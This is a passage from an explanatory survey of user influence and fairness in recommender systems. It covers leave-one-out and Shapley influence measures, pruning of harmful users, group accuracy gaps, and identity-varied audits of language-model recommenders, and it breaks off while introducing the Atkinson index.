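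The algorithms in *Power of the Few* are of the more local kind, so its scores are easier to trust. But the random starting values of matrix factorization can change the recommendation lists even if no user has left, and Eskandanian and colleagues describe no control for this. The long tail of scores is some evidence that they measured more than noise, since random changes alone would give all users about the same score.

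Leave-one-out scores can also miss influence. Suppose that Dora and Emil have identical tastes, and that a film stays on Carla's list as long as either of them is in the data. Removing just one of them changes nothing, so both score zero, even though removing both would take the film off the list. *Shapley Value-driven Data Pruning for Recommender Systems* (2025) raises the general objection that leave-one-out ignores how data points interact, and uses Shapley values instead. A Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory, is a participant's average contribution over every order in which the participants could have joined. Whichever of Dora and Emil joins first gets all the credit for the film and the other gets none, so each has a Shapley value of one half. Calculating exact values can mean evaluating every possible group of users, and twenty users can form about a million groups,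 so researchers have to estimate the values by sampling.

### Influence and good service go together

Analytis, Barkoczi and colleagues (2020), in *The Structure of Social Influence in Recommender Networks*, avoid retraining by working only with nearest-neighbour methods, in which they can see directly whose ratings are used to predict whose tastes. A person's influence is the total weight the algorithm gives her when it predicts other people's tastes. They used ratings of jokes, faces, landscapes, art and architecture from participants who had rated every item, so nobody could gain influence just by rating more.

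Influence was still unequal, and more so when the algorithm based each prediction on fewer people. The Gini index of influence averaged 0.23 across the six datasets when predictions used everyone, 0.43 when they used the five most similar people, and 0.53 when they used two. Influence was especially unequal in the largest datasets. With the five most similar people, the index was 0.62 in the jokes dataset, which had 14,116 raters, and 0.67 in the faces dataset, which had 2,513.

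In all six datasets, the people with the most influence also got the most accurate predictions. They typically had mainstream tastes but resembled some people much more than others, and the researchers attribute both advantages to these two features. In the two large datasets, accuracy differed by up to 30% between the best-served and worst-served people. This makes the concern about influence stronger than the long tail does on its own, because a user with unusual tastes gets worse recommendations and also has less effect on what the system recommends to others.

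Evening out users' influence would not necessarily help Anna, though. The system bases each prediction on a fixed number of neighbours, so reducing one person's influence increases someone else's. If it replaces Anna's closest neighbour, whose similarity to her is 0.9, with a rarely consulted user at 0.3, influence becomes more even but her prediction probably gets worse. Using more neighbours for every prediction is a gentler way to spread influence, but it also brings in people who are less like her.

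### Users who make other people's lists worse

Meister and colleagues added the sign that earlier measures lacked. They removed each user in turn, retrained the model and recorded how everyone else's NDCG changed:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \text{NDCG of user } j \text{ without user } i \;-\; \text{NDCG of user } j \text{ with user } i$$

If Ben's recommendations score 0.50 with Anna's data in the system and 0.55 without it, the difference is +0.05, and Anna's data harms him. Each user's effects were summarised in several ways, including the average change in other people's scores and the number of people helped minus the number harmed. These measures can give opposite results. For example, a user whose data makes 90 lists slightly worse and ten lists much better may improve the average score while harming more people than they help.

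They then removed the most harmful users together and tested the result on five datasets of films, music and beauty products. With item-based nearest neighbours, removing an average of 3.56% of users raised accuracy by 3%, and the gain on MovieLens 1M was over 7%. The user-based method gained only about 0.2% when they removed 0.61% of users, and matrix factorization got worse on average when they removed 0.44%. The gains are best cases, because the researchers searched for the influence score and cut-off that worked best for each algorithm and dataset. They also counted every rating as a like, even one star, so some of the harm they found may come from users whose dislikes were counted as likes.

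Many studies that prune users from the training data also drop them from the test. Meister and colleagues kept them in, but recommended only the most popular items to them. These recommendations were worse than the personalized ones, and the users who remained in the training data did about half a percentage point better than all users together.

It is hard to call this fair to the people removed, who broke no rule and whose ratings may be sincere. A higher mean does not settle whether it is fair. Suppose 1,000 users have a mean NDCG of 0.30, and the operator removes 36 of them, whose scores fall to 0.20 while everyone else's rise to 0.3105. The mean rises about 2%, to 0.307, but the 36 people have lost a third of their accuracy so that the others could gain 3.5%.

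The case for pruning depends largely on who the harmful users are, which Meister and colleagues leave to future work. *Model-agnostic post-hoc explainability for recommender systems* (2025), which applies the same kind of removal test to a neural recommender and a matrix factorization, suggests that someone who consistently rates unpopular items may introduce noise into the model. If this is common, pruning would give people with rare tastes bestsellers, the items they are least likely to want.

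But the loss seems avoidable, because a system can leave a person's ratings out of training and still use them to choose her own recommendations. With the item-based method, the operator would use the remaining users' ratings to compute which films are similar, then recommend the films most similar to those she liked. The operator would still have to justify removing her influence on other people's recommendations.

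### The case for unequal influence

Some people have more influence because their ratings are more useful. *A recommender-network perspective on the informational value of critics and crowds* (Analytis, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) combined the scores that 14 professional critics gave to Bordeaux wines with ratings by 120 amateurs on the wine app Vivino. The study used a nearest-neighbour method with five neighbours to measure how much weight each person's ratings had in the predictions for others. The average influence was 5.54 for critics and 0.47 for amateurs.

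The gap of nearly twelve to one arose mainly because critics had rated far more wines, an average of 53% compared with under 5% for amateurs, and the algorithm can only use ratings from people who have tasted the wine in question. These averages imply that critics supplied about 57% of all the ratings. They had about 58% of all the influence, so each of their ratings counted only slightly more than an amateur's.

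Analytis and colleagues distinguish influence from potential influence, which is the weight a person would have if she had rated everything. Some amateurs had more potential influence than most critics. Jeff Leve, the critic with the most potential influence, had less actual influence than some others because he had rated only 40% of the wines. The magazine *Decanter* had rated the most wines and had the most influence.

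The critics' influence also benefited the amateurs. On average, an amateur's ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with a critic's and 0.27 with another amateur's. The researchers tested how often the system could predict which of two wines a person would prefer. For the average amateur, it was right over three percentage points more often when it used only critics' ratings than when it used only other amateurs' ratings. Even the ratings of the single most similar critic gave better predictions than those of several similar amateurs. Combining both groups worked best once the system used ratings from five or more people, though only slightly. A rule that gave amateurs and critics equal influence would have made predictions worse for most amateurs. However, some amateurs got better predictions from other amateurs' ratings alone, so a system dominated by critics would give them worse predictions.

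The result for wine may not carry over to other fields. The same paper cites a study by Xavier Amatriain and colleagues in which a large crowd of amateurs predicted film tastes slightly better than selected critics. Films are cheap to watch, so amateurs can build long records, whereas fine wine is expensive. Some of the agreement over wine may also come from outside the recommender, if amateurs read a critic's score before giving their own.

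In *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, Liu, Weis and colleagues (2025) argue for unequal influence in a newer type of model. They studied location check-ins, business reviews and book reviews. They split users at the midpoint by activity, and again by the popularity of the items they chose. Active users with niche tastes made up about a quarter of users in each dataset and supplied 38% to 45% of all interactions.

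To measure how much each group's data helped, researchers trained LightGCN, a neural recommender that uses the network of links between users and items, on a random fifth of users. They then added a sample from one group, retrained the model, and measured how much recommendations improved for the original fifth. Data from active users with niche tastes raised overall accuracy the most in all three datasets, though no group's data helped much on the business reviews. It raised recall for users with niche tastes by up to 10%. Data from inactive users with mainstream tastes often helped least.

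The samples had equal numbers of people but different amounts of data, because an active niche user brings three to four times as many interactions as an inactive one. This explains some of the difference, but less of active niche users' lead over active mainstream users, who supply nearly as much data per person. Liu and colleagues then gave active niche users extra weight in training, which reduced the system's bias towards popular items and could also raise accuracy. In their experiments, making users' influence more unequal made the recommendations less concentrated on a few items. If people with unusual tastes are sometimes harmful and sometimes the most valuable, removing or favouring users for their taste alone is a poor policy.

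### How far one user could move another's list

Leave-one-out analysis measures what would happen if a person had never used the system. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, ask how much one user could change another's recommendations by rating differently. They treat this as part of user agency, a person's power over her own recommendations. For a user 1 and another user 2, they define the instability of user 1's recommendations as

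$$\max_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, d\big(P(A_1 \mid \text{user 2 rates according to } f),\; P(A_1)\big)\Big]$$

$P(A_1)$ is the system's probabilities of recommending each item to user 1, $f$ is any rule user 2 might use to rate items, and $d$ is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. Because the formula takes a maximum, it measures the worst case. In the "past" version, user 2 can change her last $k$ ratings but not which items she rated. In the "future" version, she rates the next $k$ items the system recommends to her, and each rating can alter what it recommends next.

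Sharma and colleagues computed these scores on MovieLens for a matrix factorization model and a recurrent neural network. Under matrix factorization, most pairs scored close to 0 or close to 1, so another user could change a person's recommendations either hardly at all or almost completely. An average over all pairs would hide this split. Changing five ratings produced more instability than changing one. The recurrent network was more stable, which seems to contradict the extreme sensitivity that Oh and colleagues found in similar models. The results probably differ because Sharma and colleagues passed the changed ratings through an already trained network, while Oh and colleagues retrained theirs.

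Matrix factorization left people more open to the influence of others' ratings than more stable methods did, but it also gave them more power to change their own recommendations by changing what they rated. A perfectly stable system would not be collaborative, since no one's ratings could help anyone else. It would also stop the users described by Fedorova and colleagues, who act together to promote creators they think the platform suppresses. Anyone who wants to limit users' influence on each other has to decide whether such collective action is abuse or legitimate use.

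### Newer models and large platforms

Recent work suggests that neural recommenders can rely heavily on particular groups. *Spectral Biclustering-Driven Scalability for Post-Hoc Explainability in Recommender Systems* (2026) reduces the computation needed for removal tests by deleting blocks of data, each consisting of one cluster of users and one cluster of items, and by starting each retraining from the model trained on all the data. On Amazon data, removing particular blocks affected a neural recommender more than a matrix factorization model, and removing some blocks improved the neural recommender's performance. Testing by block also detects the joint influence of users in the same cluster, but it cannot single out an influential individual.

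None of these studies measured influence on a live platform. A full leave-one-out analysis of a service with 100 million users would take 100 million training runs. An operator could instead remove a few thousand randomly chosen users, one at a time, and estimate the distribution of influence from the results, although a small sample could miss the few most influential users. Outsiders would need the operator's data for either analysis.

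Research on platforms more often measures exposure, or how much visibility creators get. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility* (2026) finds that some ranking rules give a minority of creators far more recommendations and leave most with little visibility. User-based collaborative filtering spread visibility widely, recommending 99.4% of active content at least once, with a Gini index of only 0.20. But in the experiments with jokes and faces, the same family of algorithms concentrated influence among a few raters. A platform could therefore show nearly every creator's work to someone and still let a small group of users determine what others are recommended.

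## The view that groups of users should be served equally well

In the experiments with jokes and faces, the people whose ratings had the least influence on others tended to get the least accurate predictions. Many researchers think evaluators should check for this by dividing users into groups and comparing the accuracy of each group's recommendations. The groups may be women and men, young and old, light and heavy users, or people with common and rare tastes. Ekstrand (2022), in *Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys*, calls a recommender fair to its users if, among other things, it gives them comparable quality of service.

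### How a good average can neglect a minority

Suppose a service has 900 users with mainstream tastes and 100 with niche tastes, and its engineers have to choose between two versions of the algorithm:

| | NDCG of mainstream users (900) | NDCG of niche users (100) | Mean NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.380 |
| Version 2 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.379 |

Engineers who choose by the mean score will pick version 1. Version 2 would raise the niche users' score by 40% and lower the mainstream users' score by 2.5%, but there are nine times as many mainstream users, so the mean would fall.

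If half the niche users give up on version 1 and close their accounts, the mean rises to (900 × 0.40 + 50 × 0.20) / 950 = 0.389, although nobody's list has improved. The next round of training also has less data on niche tastes, so the niche users who stayed may get even worse lists. Researchers cannot see such departures in public data. MovieLens 1M, for example, includes only people with at least 20 ratings, so it omits anyone who lost interest after rating five films.

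There is some evidence that averages favour large groups. Ekstrand and Pera (2017), in *The Demographics of Cool*, tested collaborative filtering in two domains and found that several algorithms were more accurate for the dominant demographic groups, which raised the algorithms' overall scores. *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains* (2025) raises the same concern about children, whose genre preferences differ from those of the mainstream users most research describes.

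### The gap between two groups

The basic measure is the absolute difference between two groups' mean accuracy:

$$\text{gap} = \left|\,\frac{1}{|Z_1|}\sum_{i \in Z_1} M_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|Z_2|}\sum_{i \in Z_2} M_i\,\right|$$

Here $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the groups, $|Z_1|$ and $|Z_2|$ are their sizes, and $M_i$ is the accuracy of user $i$'s list, such as its NDCG.

In system B from the first section, the five users score 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. If the last two are the only women, the men's mean is 0.77, the women's is 0.10 and the gap is 0.67. If the women are instead users 1 and 4, both means are 0.5 and the gap is zero. The Gini index is 0.384 in both cases because it doesn't depend on which users are women. The gap does not measure inequality within each group.

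Departures can distort the gap as well as the mean. Suppose that half of the 100 niche users score 0.30 under version 1 and the other half 0.10. If poor service drives away the lower-scoring half, the gap between niche and mainstream users falls from 0.20 to 0.10, which makes the service appear fairer.

### Equally good recommendations, or the same ones?

Some fairness measures test whether each group gets the same recommendations, regardless of what its members like. This standard is called demographic parity, or independence. For ratings, it requires the average prediction to be the same for women and men. *Beyond Parity* (Yao and Huang, 2017) argues that the standard is wrong for recommenders because preferences vary with gender, age and race. In the paper's MovieLens data, women gave musicals an average of 3.79 stars and men gave them 3.58. A system that predicted the same average for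 both would misjudge at least one group.

Their own measures compare prediction errors. Their running example is a university course recommender that learns about computer science courses mostly from men's ratings, and so may underestimate how much some women would enjoy them. For each course $j$, let $e_j$ be the average prediction for the disadvantaged group minus that group's average true rating, and let $e'_j$ be the same difference for the advantaged group. The four measures, averaged over $n$ courses, are:

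$$U_{\text{value}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j |e_j - e'_j| \qquad U_{\text{absolute}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \big|\,|e_j| - |e'_j|\,\big|$$

$$U_{\text{under}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \big|\max(0,-e_j) - \max(0,-e'_j)\big| \qquad U_{\text{over}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \big|\max(0,e_j) - \max(0,e'_j)\big|$$

For a single course, they work out as follows:

| Women's error | Men's error | Value | Absolute | Underestimation | Overestimation |
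|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| +1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

In the second row, the predictions are equally far off for both groups, so absolute unfairness is zero, but the system still steers women away from the course and men towards it. Underestimation matters most when a missing recommendation does serious harm, for example when a gifted student never hears of a subject she would excel in. Overestimation matters more when people spend a lot of time checking each suggestion.

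Yao and Huang present absolute unfairness as a measure of prediction quality for each type of user, but the formula averages errors across people before taking the absolute value. If the system overrates one woman's interest in a course by two points and underrates another's by two, the errors cancel and the measure counts no error for the pair. The gap in NDCG avoids this problem because it scores each person's recommendations before averaging.

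Yao and Huang simulated 400 students and 300 courses to see where unfairness comes from. They tested the effects of making women who enjoy science and technology a small minority and of making some students less likely to rate certain courses. Either change alone raised all four measures of unfairness, and both together raised them most, even though every simulated rating was sincere. They then trained a matrix factorization model with a penalty for unfairness. Penalising value unfairness cut it from 0.649 to 0.245. Penalising unequal average predictions brought those averages closer together but raised value unfairness to 0.697, which supports their case against demographic parity.

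The effect on real ratings was much smaller. For 2,953 MovieLens users and 1,006 films in genres with a marked gender difference, the penalty lowered value unfairness only from 0.234 to 0.223. The simulated students were far more unevenly distributed than the film raters, and men and women differed mainly in how often they rated films in these genres. Both gave action films an average of 3.45 stars, but men rated an average of 83 of them and women 52.

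### Audits by age and gender

The best-known audit is *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues, 2018). They trained common algorithms on MovieLens film ratings and Last.fm listening records, scored each user's list mainly by NDCG, and compared the average scores of men and women and of several age groups. Of the 6,040 people in the MovieLens data, 1,709 are women. Accuracy differed between demographic groups on both kinds of data, but the larger group did not always get more accurate recommendations, so a majority's weight in the training data is only part of the explanation.

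The researchers also retrained the algorithms on data resampled so that men and women contributed equally, which narrowed the gender gap. They warn, however, that popularity bias complicates the comparison. Offline tests tend to reward systems for recommending popular items, so a group that likes popular items may appear better served than it is.

In *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2021) repeated and extended the audit. Accuracy was lower for women than for men and fell steadily with age. It was higher for people from countries with more users in the data. But how much a person used the service and how popular their choices were also strongly predicted accuracy, and both varied between demographic groups.

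A gender gap can arise even if the algorithm treats women and men with similar records the same way. Suppose heavy users have an NDCG of 0.40 and light users 0.20, whatever their gender. If 70% of men and 40% of women are heavy users, the averages are 0.34 for men and 0.28 for women. Someone who puts accuracy first would attribute this gap of 0.06 to women's shorter records. But light use may result from bad recommendations, in which case comparing only people with equal usage would remove part of the harm from the measurement. Offline data alone can't establish whether the light use or the bad recommendations came first.

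Auditors often lack the data to compare groups of users. Ekstrand and Pera point out that later MovieLens datasets do not include age or gender. *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Boratto, Fenu and colleagues, 2022) started with a Last.fm dataset of about 1,000 listeners and had 268 left after removing those with very short records and those who had not stated both their age and gender. People who state their age and gender may also differ from those who don't.

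An operator can guess a missing attribute from behaviour, but wrong guesses make a gap look smaller. If there are as many women as men and the true gap between them is 0.10, an operator that misclassifies a fifth of each group at random will measure a gap of only 0.06. Asking users directly gives better measurements, but it requires them to give personal details to a company that may use them for other purposes.

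Even with complete data, evaluators have to decide how to divide users into groups. Boratto and colleagues merged seven age ranges into two groups of similar size because most of the methods they tested could handle only two. A two-way split can hide differences within each group. If teenagers and pensioners both get poor recommendations and everyone in between gets good ones, the average quality may be the same for both groups.

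Groups also overlap. In this imaginary example, the four subgroups are of equal size:

| | Under 35 | 35 and over | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Men | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Audits by gender and by age can each find no gap even when young women and older men score 0.20 lower than everyone else. But checking every combination of attributes soon produces groups too small to measure reliably. Two genders, seven age ranges and twenty countries make 280 groups, with an average of about 22 people each in a dataset the size of MovieLens 1M. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the mean of a group that size has a standard error of about 0.06, and the largest of the many gaps would often be due to chance.

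### Listeners with unusual tastes

Evaluators can avoid asking for personal details by grouping people according to what they consume. Kowald, Schedl and Lex (2019) did this for Last.fm listeners in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation*, following a study of films by Himan Abdollahpouri and colleagues. Kowald's team scored each listener by how far their listening history overlapped with that of all users combined, then selected three groups of 1,000: those with the lowest scores, those around the median and those with the highest.

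The researchers put play counts on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and measured how far each algorithm's predictions were off. The table gives the average error for two of their four personalised algorithms:

| | Least mainstream | Middle | Most mainstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-based nearest neighbours | 49.8 | 42.5 | 46.0 |
| Non-negative matrix factorization | 38.5 | 30.6 | 37.3 |

The least mainstream listeners had the largest errors under all four algorithms, and the differences were statistically significant. With matrix factorization, however, their error was only 3% larger than that of the most mainstream listeners, and 26% larger than the middle group's. People in the middle group had listened to an average of 715 artists, compared with around 500 in the other two groups, and Kowald and colleagues think this is probably why the middle group had the smallest errors. The number of artists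 people had listened to therefore seems to matter at least as much as unusual taste in these results.

They also tested whether recommendations were more popular than what people already listened to:

$$\Delta\text{GAP} = \frac{\text{average popularity of recommended artists} - \text{average popularity in users' records}}{\text{average popularity in users' records}}$$

If 5% of users have heard the typical artist in a group's records and 20% have heard the typical artist the system recommends to that group, the result is 3. A result of 0 means the recommendations match the group's usual level of popularity. In the film study, the increase was largest for people with niche tastes. In the music study, most algorithms recommended artists that were too popular for all three groups, with no clear difference between them. The music study reproduced the accuracy gap from the film study better than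 it reproduced this popularity result, perhaps because the music catalogue was about ninety times larger.

### Closing the gap between active and less active users

Operators also know how active each person is. In *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) used three sets of Amazon purchases and reviews, covering beauty products, groceries and health products. They ranked users by number of interactions, total spending and the most expensive item bought, and called the top 5% in each ranking "advantaged" and the rest "disadvantaged". All four algorithms they tested were more accurate for the top 5%.

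They then re-ranked the finished lists. For each user the original algorithm supplies $N$ candidates, and a program selects $K$ of them by solving:

$$\max_W \sum_i \sum_j W_{ij} S_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{gap}(W) \le \varepsilon, \quad \sum_j W_{ij} = K$$

$S_{ij}$ is the algorithm's estimate of how much user $i$ wants item $j$, and $W_{ij}$ is 1 if the item makes the final list and 0 otherwise. The program maximizes the total estimated preference while keeping the gap between the groups to at most $\varepsilon$.

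For a neural recommender on the grocery data, with users ranked by number of interactions, NDCG changed as follows:

| | Active users | Less active users | All users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.683 | 0.361 | 0.389 | 0.322 |
| After | 0.500 | 0.392 | 0.401 | 0.108 |

The gap between active users and everyone else fell by two thirds, and overall accuracy rose slightly. But about 86% of the narrowing came from worse lists for active users and only 14% from better lists for everyone else, so this was mostly levelling down. When users were ranked by their most expensive purchase, the gap almost vanished because the advantaged users' NDCG fell from 0.515 to 0.388, while the others' rose only from 0.381 to 0.390.

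The rule encourages this because active users were the smaller group, about 8.5% of the people tested, judging by the overall scores. Lowering one active user's score narrows the gap about as much as raising the scores of eleven less active users by the same amount each. A program that minimizes changes will therefore tend to degrade the smaller group's lists.

The choice of accuracy score also exaggerated the original gap. Li and colleagues set the limit on F1, which combines precision with recall. Almost four in five grocery shoppers had fewer than ten interactions in the training data, so the tenth of their records held out for testing typically contained about one item. The highest possible F1 for a list of ten is 0.18 when there is one liked item to find and 0.46 when there are three. Before re-ranking, the less active users scored 0.125 and the active users 0.360, so each group may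 have been fairly close to its maximum possible score. When the researchers required equal F1, the active users' NDCG fell below that of the less active users.

### What happened when others repeated it

Rahmani, Naghiaei and colleagues (2022), in *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems*, point out that the original method assumes the re-ranker knows which items each person finds relevant, which a working system has to estimate. They re-implemented the method using estimates from the training data and tested it with six algorithms on eight datasets of films, books, music, shopping, reviews and location check-ins.

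On average, the method still worked, shrinking the gap by 42% and raising overall NDCG by 4.4%. Rahmani and colleagues attribute the rise to the less active users being the majority. That explains why better lists for these users raise the mean, but not how the method produces better lists by rearranging the algorithm's own suggestions without information about which are right. The gap shrank more on datasets with more interactions per user, and least on the two Amazon datasets, although shopping was the only domain in the original study.

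They also tried a second way of dividing users, which labelled as advantaged the 20% with the most popular items in their records. On Last.fm the choice reversed the result. The same neural recommender had these NDCG scores before any re-ranking:

| Advantaged group | Advantaged users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% by activity | 0.039 | 0.042 |
| Top 20% by number of popular items | 0.068 | 0.035 |

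An auditor who used the activity cut-off would conclude that this system served the less active users slightly better, while one who used the other cut-off would find that it served the advantaged group almost twice as well. The dataset probably explains the first result. The most active 5% on Last.fm had about 27 relevant items each and the rest about 24, so the activity cut-off separated users who hardly differed. On Epinions, a review site, the figures were 91 and 24.

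Re-ranking under the popular-item grouping reduced overall accuracy on Last.fm for five of the six algorithms. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that a fixed cut-off does not transfer well between domains, and suggest grouping users by several features at once, for instance by clustering. That would avoid an arbitrary threshold, but it might be hard to explain to users why they are in a particular cluster.

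Boratto and colleagues compared a wider range of remedies. They found 15 published methods for making recommenders fairer to users and managed to reproduce eight, including Li and colleagues' re-ranking and the resampling from the 2018 audit. The other six changed how the model was trained, adjusted its predictions or, in one case, added invented users whose ratings made the errors more even. The original tests had used different data and mostly compared each method with an unmodified recommender.

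When Boratto and colleagues tested the methods under the same conditions, with users grouped by gender and age, the methods did not consistently reduce accuracy. But only a few substantially reduced unfairness, and they rarely did so by both of the standards applied, which were equal accuracy and predictions independent of the group. Yao and Huang's argument gives reason to expect this, since the two standards conflict when the groups' tastes differ. The smaller group was not always served worse.

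Small gaps in these tests may be due to chance. With 268 listeners in two equal halves, and individual scores with a standard deviation of 0.3, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.03, because the gap is an absolute difference and so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. Still, the mixed record supports Ekstrand's advice to design a remedy for the specific problem instead of applying a general-purpose fairness method.

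### Asking a language model under different identities

A language model can recommend films to someone with no history on any service, and people may mention who they are when they ask. Evaluators can therefore run a new kind of test, in which they send the same request several times, change only the stated identity, and compare the recommendations.

*Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?* (2023) introduced a benchmark of this kind called FaiRLLM. A neutral request asks for songs or films for a fan of a particular singer or director. Other versions of the request also state one of eight attributes of the fan, such as age, gender, race, religion or occupation. The evaluator measures how similar each identity's lists are to the neutral ones, and how much that similarity varies between identities. If the similarity is 0.70 for Christians, 0.60 for Buddhists and 0.55 for Muslims, the range is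 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.06. A value of 0 on either measure would mean that every identity's lists were equally close to the neutral ones, though not necessarily identical to them. The researchers found ChatGPT's recommendations unfair by this standard.

Later studies found the same pattern in other models. *Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems* (2026) tested Google's Gemini with its randomness turned off. The largest disparities in music recommendations were by religion, continent, occupation and country, while those in film recommendations were by race, country, continent and religion. *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) found significant differences by gender and race in the wording of product suggestions.

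*HALF* (2025) compared several models released in 2025, including Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Its scores, apparently Jaccard similarities, indicate how much the recommendations overlap when the stated gender, ethnicity or age changes:

| | Requests for recent items | Requests for top-rated items |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 0.483 | 0.534 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.499 | 0.535 |
| o4-mini | 0.285 to 0.317 | 0.312 to 0.369 |

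*HALF* describes the recommendations of Claude 4 and GPT-4.1 as largely insensitive to identity. That seems generous, since a Jaccard similarity of 0.5 means that a third of the list changed, and 0.3 means that more than half of it did.

Some of this change may not be due to identity. Language models usually have some randomness, so the same request sent twice can produce different lists, and a fair test has to subtract that variation. Even with the randomness turned off, a model may react to trivial changes in wording. In the Gemini study, misspelling the identity or asking in French caused large changes, and a similarity score that compares the order of 25 recommendations fell below 0.6. Adding a meaningless phrase of the same length to the neutral request would give a better baseline.

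These tests also revive the question of whether groups should get the same recommendations or equally good ones. They compare lists without checking whether anyone likes the items. If a 70-year-old mentions her age because she wants it taken into account, a list identical to a teenager's might serve her worse. *PerFairX* (2025), which added personality traits to requests for ChatGPT and DeepSeek, reports tension between matching a user's personality, treating demographic groups alike and recommending accurately. To test for equal service, evaluators would need real people's preferences so they could see whether stating an identity makes the recommendations more accurate for some groups than for others.

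## The view that the spread across individuals is what counts

Even if a recommender serves women and men equally well on average, it may serve some women very well and others very badly. Some researchers therefore want evaluators to measure the spread over all users, without first dividing them into groups. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *Stairway to Fairness*, applied the same measures to groups and to individuals, and found that recommendations can be highly fair to groups and very unfair to individuals. Eight imaginary users show how this can happen:

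| | NDCG of each user | Mean | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.8, 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Men | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| All eight | | 0.4 | 0.45 |

Two of the four women get nothing they like, but the gap between the two groups and a Gini index computed from the two group means are both zero.

The study used four small open language models as recommenders: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, GLM-4 and Ministral. Each model received two kinds of prompt, one with only the user's history and one that added three personal attributes, such as gender, age and occupation. This made eight runs on each of three datasets, which covered 620 MovieLens users, 523 job seekers and 16,611 Last.fm listeners. Combining the attributes produced 12, 36 and 29 groups. For GLM-4 without the attributes, the Gini indexes of NDCG were:

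| | Between groups | Across individuals |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 0.130 | 0.705 |
| Last.fm | 0.162 | 0.462 |
| Job seekers | 0.828 | 0.956 |

The job recommendations had a mean NDCG of only 0.041 and were very uneven, both across individuals and between groups. In the other two datasets, comparing groups would have shown little inequality. The spread within groups was almost as large as the spread across all users, however the researchers grouped them. No individual measure consistently ranked the eight runs in the same order as a group measure, so Rampisela and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds.

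Part of the contrast arises because averaging evens out the good and bad results within a group. Individual scores on MovieLens had a standard deviation of 0.33. The means of random groups of 31 people, the median group size, would have had a standard deviation of about 0.06. The real groups' means had a standard deviation of 0.055, so gender, age and occupation seem to explain very little about who got good recommendations. The "stairway" in the title is the rise in group unfairness as the researchers split users by one, two and then three attributes. Random splits would also produce some of that rise, because smaller groups have noisier means.

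Most of the individual inequality comes from users who were recommended nothing they liked. If a share $z$ of users score zero and the Gini index among the rest is $G'$, the index for everyone is $z + (1-z)G'$. On MovieLens, 62.3% of users had no liked film in their list of ten, so the index could not have been lower than 0.623. Among the remaining users it was about 0.22. Some of the zero scores may be noise.

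### Reporting the whole distribution

In *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation*, Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz (2023) argue that evaluators should show how benefits are distributed instead of relying on a mean. Almost any change to a recommender helps some people and hurts others, and a developer who sees only the mean cannot tell how many people are in each group or how much they gain or lose.

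Their worked example is deciding whether to replace item-based nearest neighbours with matrix factorization on MovieLens. They tested both on 1,500 users and scored the lists by rank-biased precision. This measure gives less credit for items lower in the list, on the assumption that a reader continues from each item to the next with a fixed probability, here 0.8.

| | Mean | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
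|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 0.061 | 0 | 0.021 | 0.173 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.057 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.163 |

Matrix factorization had the higher mean, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), so a developer might have dropped the method. More than half of the users did better with it, though often only slightly, and about 30% did worse. The 10th percentile rounds to zero for both systems, so at least a tenth of users found nothing they liked near the top of the list with each system, though not necessarily the same users.

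The most useful finding came from splitting the results by gender. Nearest neighbours gave women worse recommendations than men, and women received most of the improvement, with no average loss for men. When the researchers repeated the experiment 50 times with different data splits and starting values, the overall gain was unstable but the gender gap narrowed consistently. Their own example therefore supports comparing groups as well as looking at individuals.

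They also compare two pairs of search systems. The first pair differed by only 0.003 in mean accuracy, which was statistically significant, but accuracy changed by no more than about 0.04 on any query. The second pair differed by 0.06, which was not significant, but accuracy on some queries changed by as much as 0.6. People would be far more likely to notice the difference between the second pair.

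Ekstrand and colleagues admit that full distributions take up space, need careful interpretation and can require many repeated runs. They also warn against searching through results until some subgroup shows an improvement. Full distributions are also hard to use in programs that choose an algorithm's settings, because these typically need a single number to maximize. Several measures compress the distribution into one number, but they are based on different definitions of unfairness.

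### Standard deviation and the Atkinson index

The simplest measure is the standard deviation of users' scores:

$$SD = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar x)^2}$$

The standard deviation is 0.40 for the four women in the example and 0.22 for the four men. Researchers have applied it to users' NDCG scores, and have used its square, the variance, for errors in predicted ratings. Halving every score halves the standard deviation but does not change the Gini index, so the two measures can rank systems in opposite orders.

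Neither measure lets an evaluator choose how much the lowest scores should matter. The Atkinson index, which economists developed partly for this reason, has an adjustable "aversion to inequality", $\varepsilon$:

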